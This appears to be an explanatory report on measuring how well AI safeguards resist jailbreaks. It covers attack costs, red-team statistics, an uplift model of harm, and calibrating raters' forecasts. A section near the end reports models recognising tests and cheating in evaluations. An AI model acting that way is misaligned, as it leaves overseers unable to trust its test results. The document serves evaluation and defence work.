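Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these because the series that Bengio and colleagues collected covers models released up to July 2025 and counts successes within ten tries rather than one.

Averages over attempts also hide differences between attackers. Figures from Gray Swan's public competitions show that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people (26%) had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. So either most people gave up early or some were far better than others.

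Another measure is the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July, less than $300 was enough to defeat the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and an attacker who chose Grok's weakest area needed only $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Even that may be within an attacker's budget, since the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000.

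The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

Each of those times comes from one search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If the testers had the same chance of success in every hour, a single seven-hour search would be compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours (at 95% confidence). Search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more only about 5% of the time, so the second system probably was stronger, but the factor of 40 is a very rough guide to how much stronger.

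Protection also varies with the kind of request. AISI often found safeguards much easier to bypass outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's team got hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Raters also cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. In data from one public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

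Later and stronger tests have often overturned reports that a safeguard stopped nearly every attack. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, as Davies also reports in *State of Jailbreaks*. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation may reduce the effort an attack takes, so a figure in expert hours may no longer describe that effort accurately.

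### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds. If the filter really failed 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. In general, the upper limit after n attempts without a success is about 3/n. A service that receives 10,000 such requests a month could have a perfect record in this test and still answer about 100 of them.

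In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If the testers tried ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, they effectively made ten attempts, and the upper limit is 26%. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones they tried, so an attacker with a different idea might succeed every time.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, a stricter way of reporting such results. Researchers decide in advance the largest effect they could accept, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. If the acceptable failure rate is 2%, a filter passes after 300 attempts to get past it without a success but not after 100, because 100 such attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

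### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

Test results in hours and percentages still have to be converted into estimates of harm. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues does this with an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds.

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of what a novice would need. Red-teamers try to get them answered in any order and wording, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered over time.

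A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time for each account ban. The developer then merges the curves and extends them to cover longer attempts.

Experts supply the other inputs:

- the number of attempts a year and the damage from a success
- how long novices are willing to keep trying
- the chance of success after a given time, with no AI and with an unprotected model
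- how many requests a novice would make per day

In the model, safeguards do only one thing, which is to slow the novice down. If a novice makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes

r/Q + E(r) days

where E(r) is the time needed to get round the safeguards for r requests. Some novices will give up before they get far enough.

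Clymer and colleagues give no final risk figure, so the numbers in this example are invented. Novices make 20 attempts a year and, with an unprotected model, each makes two requests a day. Getting round the safeguards adds half a day to each request, which doubles the time the work takes. A novice who spends 60 days therefore gets as far as one who spends 30 days with an unprotected model.

| Days the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success with no AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
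|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 30% | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |
| 120 | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| **Average** | | **0.25%** | **2.3%** | **0.78%** |

Over 20 attempts, that is 0.05 successes a year with no AI, 0.46 with the unprotected model and about 0.16 with safeguards. The model therefore adds 0.41 successes a year without safeguards and 0.11 with them, so the safeguards remove about 74% of the added risk. Multiplying by the damage from each success gives the expected harm. (The paper's printed formula for harm with no AI uses the success curve for the unprotected model. This must be a slip, because it would mean that no AI assistant could ever add risk.)

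Suppose a novice finds a universal jailbreak on the first day and it keeps working. The safeguards then delay the novice by one day in total instead of half a day per request. A novice with 30 days gets 29 days of unprotected use, and nearly all the added risk returns. How long a jailbreak lasts can matter much more than how long it takes to find. Having to spend seven hours finding one would hardly put anyone off a two-month project. The search time matters more if novices need much longer than experts, as AISI expects, or if the developer keeps fixing the weaknesses so that attackers have to start again.

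Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the limit, because novices still need time to finish what they are doing. The developer has promised to act within one month, by restricting access if necessary. But the three months depend on the example's settings, and the one month has to include the time it takes to notice the problem. Criminals who keep a jailbreak to themselves could use it for more than a month. Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of harms that take only a few days.

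### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false but that developers can choose a cautious version of every assumption.

The number of attempts is probably the hardest assumption to defend. The model treats it as fixed, so it doesn't account for AI encouraging more people to try. If the assistant's release doubled the number from 20 to 40, it would add 0.26 successes a year with safeguards instead of 0.11. The study of cyberattacks by Murray, Quarks and colleagues also showed that experts are especially unsure about this kind of input.

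The model also assumes that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. A real novice who can't get one question answered might look it up elsewhere, in which case the safeguard delays them less than estimated from the red team's curve.

The finished argument relies on expert judgement at seven points. For example, expert judgement is the evidence that the test requests are representative and that the experts' own estimates are cautious. If each judgement had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only about a 70% chance that all seven were right. These judgements are fairly specific, though, and a developer can measure how good its experts are at some of them.

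### Correcting a rating step by step

Suppose a developer has a filter meant to stop a chatbot from writing fraudulent messages, a harm common enough to count. The developer first defines the claim to be rated. In the week before release, testers with ordinary accounts, public tools and two working days each will make 1,000 attempts to get a usable message. The rating is for the share of attempts that succeed, compared with the same model with the filter off, which answers nearly all of them.

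Five raters then study the same evidence about the filter. Before the test starts, each separately records a best guess of the share of attempts that will get through and the probability that this share will exceed 5%. An outside organisation keeps the forecasts so that nobody can change them later.

In the test, 80 of the 1,000 attempts (8%) get through. The last column gives the Brier scores for the 5% question, and lower is better.

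| Rater | Best guess | Chance of more than 5% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| B | 2% | 20% | 0.64 |
| C | 3% | 30% | 0.49 |
| D | 6% | 60% | 0.16 |
| E | 9% | 80% | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.43. Suppose more than 5% of attempts got through in 12 of 20 earlier tests of similar filters. Someone who knew only that record, and therefore said 60%, would have scored 0.16. E did best, but one test isn't enough to tell whether E is a good judge or says 80% about every filter.

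The 20 earlier tests can serve as seed questions if the raters made their forecasts without knowing the results. Suppose the measured share was typically twice the group's median guess, and was between half and six times that guess in 18 of the 20 tests. The median guess for the new filter is 3%, so the corrected forecast is 6%, with a range of 1.5% to 18% that should contain the result about 90% of the time. The organisers could also use the earlier tests to weight the raters, as in Cooke's model, but weighting can't remove an error that all the raters share.

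Next, the developer ties each word to a measured range. "Strong" could mean that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 1%, "moderate" that it is below 10%, and "weak" anything higher. The interval for this filter runs from about 6.5% to 9.8%, so the filter is moderate. Under this rule, nobody could call a filter strong after fewer than about 300 independent attempts.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a system modelled on CVSS that would give jailbreaks fixed grades based on the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. Such grades would help distinguish a jailbreak that unlocks everything from one that gets a single answer. But graders could disagree, as CVSS users did. The Forum could check for this by asking several people to grade the same jailbreaks separately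 before anyone relies on the results.

The last step is to revise the rating after release. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak in the third week. Testers use it in 200 attempts, and 130 (65%) get through. If a tenth of real attempts use the published method and the rest succeed as often as before, the overall share is

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 65% = 13.7%

The filter will stay weak until the developer fixes it. The right figure is 65% against a fraudster who is sure to use the published method.

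Incident counts also need correcting, because developers don't detect every incident. If a developer knows of 12 successful frauds, and its monitor catches 40% of the frauds that testers plant, the true number is probably about 30. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Without an estimate of how many such cases Anthropic misses, a rater can't tell whether the true number is slightly higher than five or many times higher.

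Safeguards can also change without an incident. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most scores were stable between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change made the model more useful, but another update could weaken its refusals just as quietly. Developers should therefore repeat their tests even when they see no sign of a problem.

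### What anyone has tried so far

No published trial seems to have tested this whole procedure, or asked people who rate safeguards to forecast the results of attack tests. The closest precedent for the procedure is EPSS, which learns from recorded attacks. The closest precedent for blind forecasting is the predictions that researchers collected before the results of the Active Site trial came out.

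Those forecasters expected too many successes, whereas the invented raters expected too few, so doubling the forecasts for the laboratory trial would have made the forecasts much less accurate. A developer therefore has to base any correction on tests of similar safeguards against similar attackers. If it has tested only filters, it has no basis for correcting ratings of its whistleblower policy.

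*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar test of a model, OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that a biology experiment will support a hypothesis. The 21 results came from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model could not have read the answers. Organisers could also test human raters on results that have not been shared, but they would need more questions, because someone guessing at random on 21 yes-or-no questions would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time.

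Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting with a formula instead. Researchers would use past trials to work out how a model's benchmark scores relate to how much it helps attackers, then predict the result for each new model from its scores. They would run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a limit. This would save a lot of time, but fitting the formula takes many good trials, and researchers have few.

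### Secrecy, cost and tests that wear out

Publishing a forecast of 3% and a result of 8% doesn't reveal how any attack worked, though developers may still object that publishing test results helps attackers. Criminals can use league tables to choose which model to try first, but when an attack costs $24, they can easily find this out themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register of planned trials and review the methods before the trials begin. An institute could also store the raters' forecasts there and check that a developer hasn't published only its successes.

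The expense is a fair objection, especially for small companies, but testers don't always have to finish a test. If 20 of the first 50 attempts get past the fraud filter, its failure rate will be at least 2% even if it blocks all of the remaining 950, so the filter can't be strong. AISI has released an open-source tool called optstop that continues an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is good enough. The forecasts take only a few hours of the raters' time.

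Tests also lose their value when developers train their models to pass them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the hypothetical developer trains on the red team's attacks only through routine fixes that real attackers would also face. Developers can check for this problem by comparing how often old and new attacks of similar difficulty succeed. If 1% of the old attacks and 9% of the new ones get through, the rating should use the 9%.

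Raters may adapt too. If they learn that the organisers double every guess, they may start to guess higher, and the doubled guesses will then be too high. The organisers therefore have to recalculate the correction regularly.

A test can stop being informative even if nobody has trained for it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models beat the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built. Once models reach the top of a test, it can't show how much more dangerous the next model is, and raters need to know this to judge how much harm a safeguard has to prevent.

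### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell that someone is testing it, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This is a small problem when testing a separate filter that only classifies text. It is more serious when testing the model's own refusals, and most serious when testing whether a model would act against its developer.

Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that their test would be representative, partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. More recent evidence makes this harder to assume. In Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested often seemed connected to its choices, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model can cheat without knowing it is being tested, but cheating also makes its score a poor guide to what it can or will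 do.

Developers can test a model on invented requests and on similar ones from real use, with personal details removed. If the model refuses 99% of the invented requests and 90% of the real ones, the second figure is the better basis for a rating. The comparison won't help if the model detects that both sets are tests, so a small difference between the two figures is only weak reassurance.

### Harms too rare to count

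Testing cannot directly show that a safeguard prevents catastrophes. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that it meets this rule.

Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. This limit is loose, because ten years without an attack would rule out only average rates above about 0.3 a year, or about one attack every three years.

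Researchers therefore test stand-ins for the harm, which can be misleading. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus experiment as people using only the internet. In the Active Site trial, however, novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than novices without it. The participants and models differed, but anyone who predicted the second result from the first would have been badly wrong. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of how far biosecurity tests are from estimates of real-world risk.

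Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before they rely on it. They suggest that it should explain, at minimum, more than a quarter of the variation in that performance, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained. A developer can still test parts of its argument, such as how long its filter delays an attacker. It should then state which numbers come from tests and which from opinion, because correcting ratings against filter tests doesn't make an expert's estimate of the number of attackers more accurate.

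### What outside evaluators can now do

Some outside evaluators now have enough access to carry out several of these steps. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One had all the safeguards meant for the public release, one had its biology classifiers switched off, and one had no biological safeguards. The version without biological safeguards provides the baseline needed to rate effectiveness, and the others help show what each layer adds.

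Testing the layers separately showed that an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening when the classifiers were off, although it refused them all with full safeguards. A rater who had seen only the results with full safeguards could have overrated the model's own refusals. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

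The main limitation was time. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, so it had only a week to test the nearly final versions. Clymer and colleagues recommend letting red teams search for months after release. Even when an evaluation is short, forecasts can be collected before it begins.

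If their agreements allow it, the four organisations that OpenAI named as embedded assessors in November could ask OpenAI's staff to forecast the result of each test beforehand, then publish how far off the forecasts were without describing the attacks. Two of the organisations could also rate the same safeguard separately to measure reliability. One test a month would produce 12 results in a year, which would be enough for a rough correction if the staff consistently underestimated attackers, but too few to tell which staff members were the best judges.
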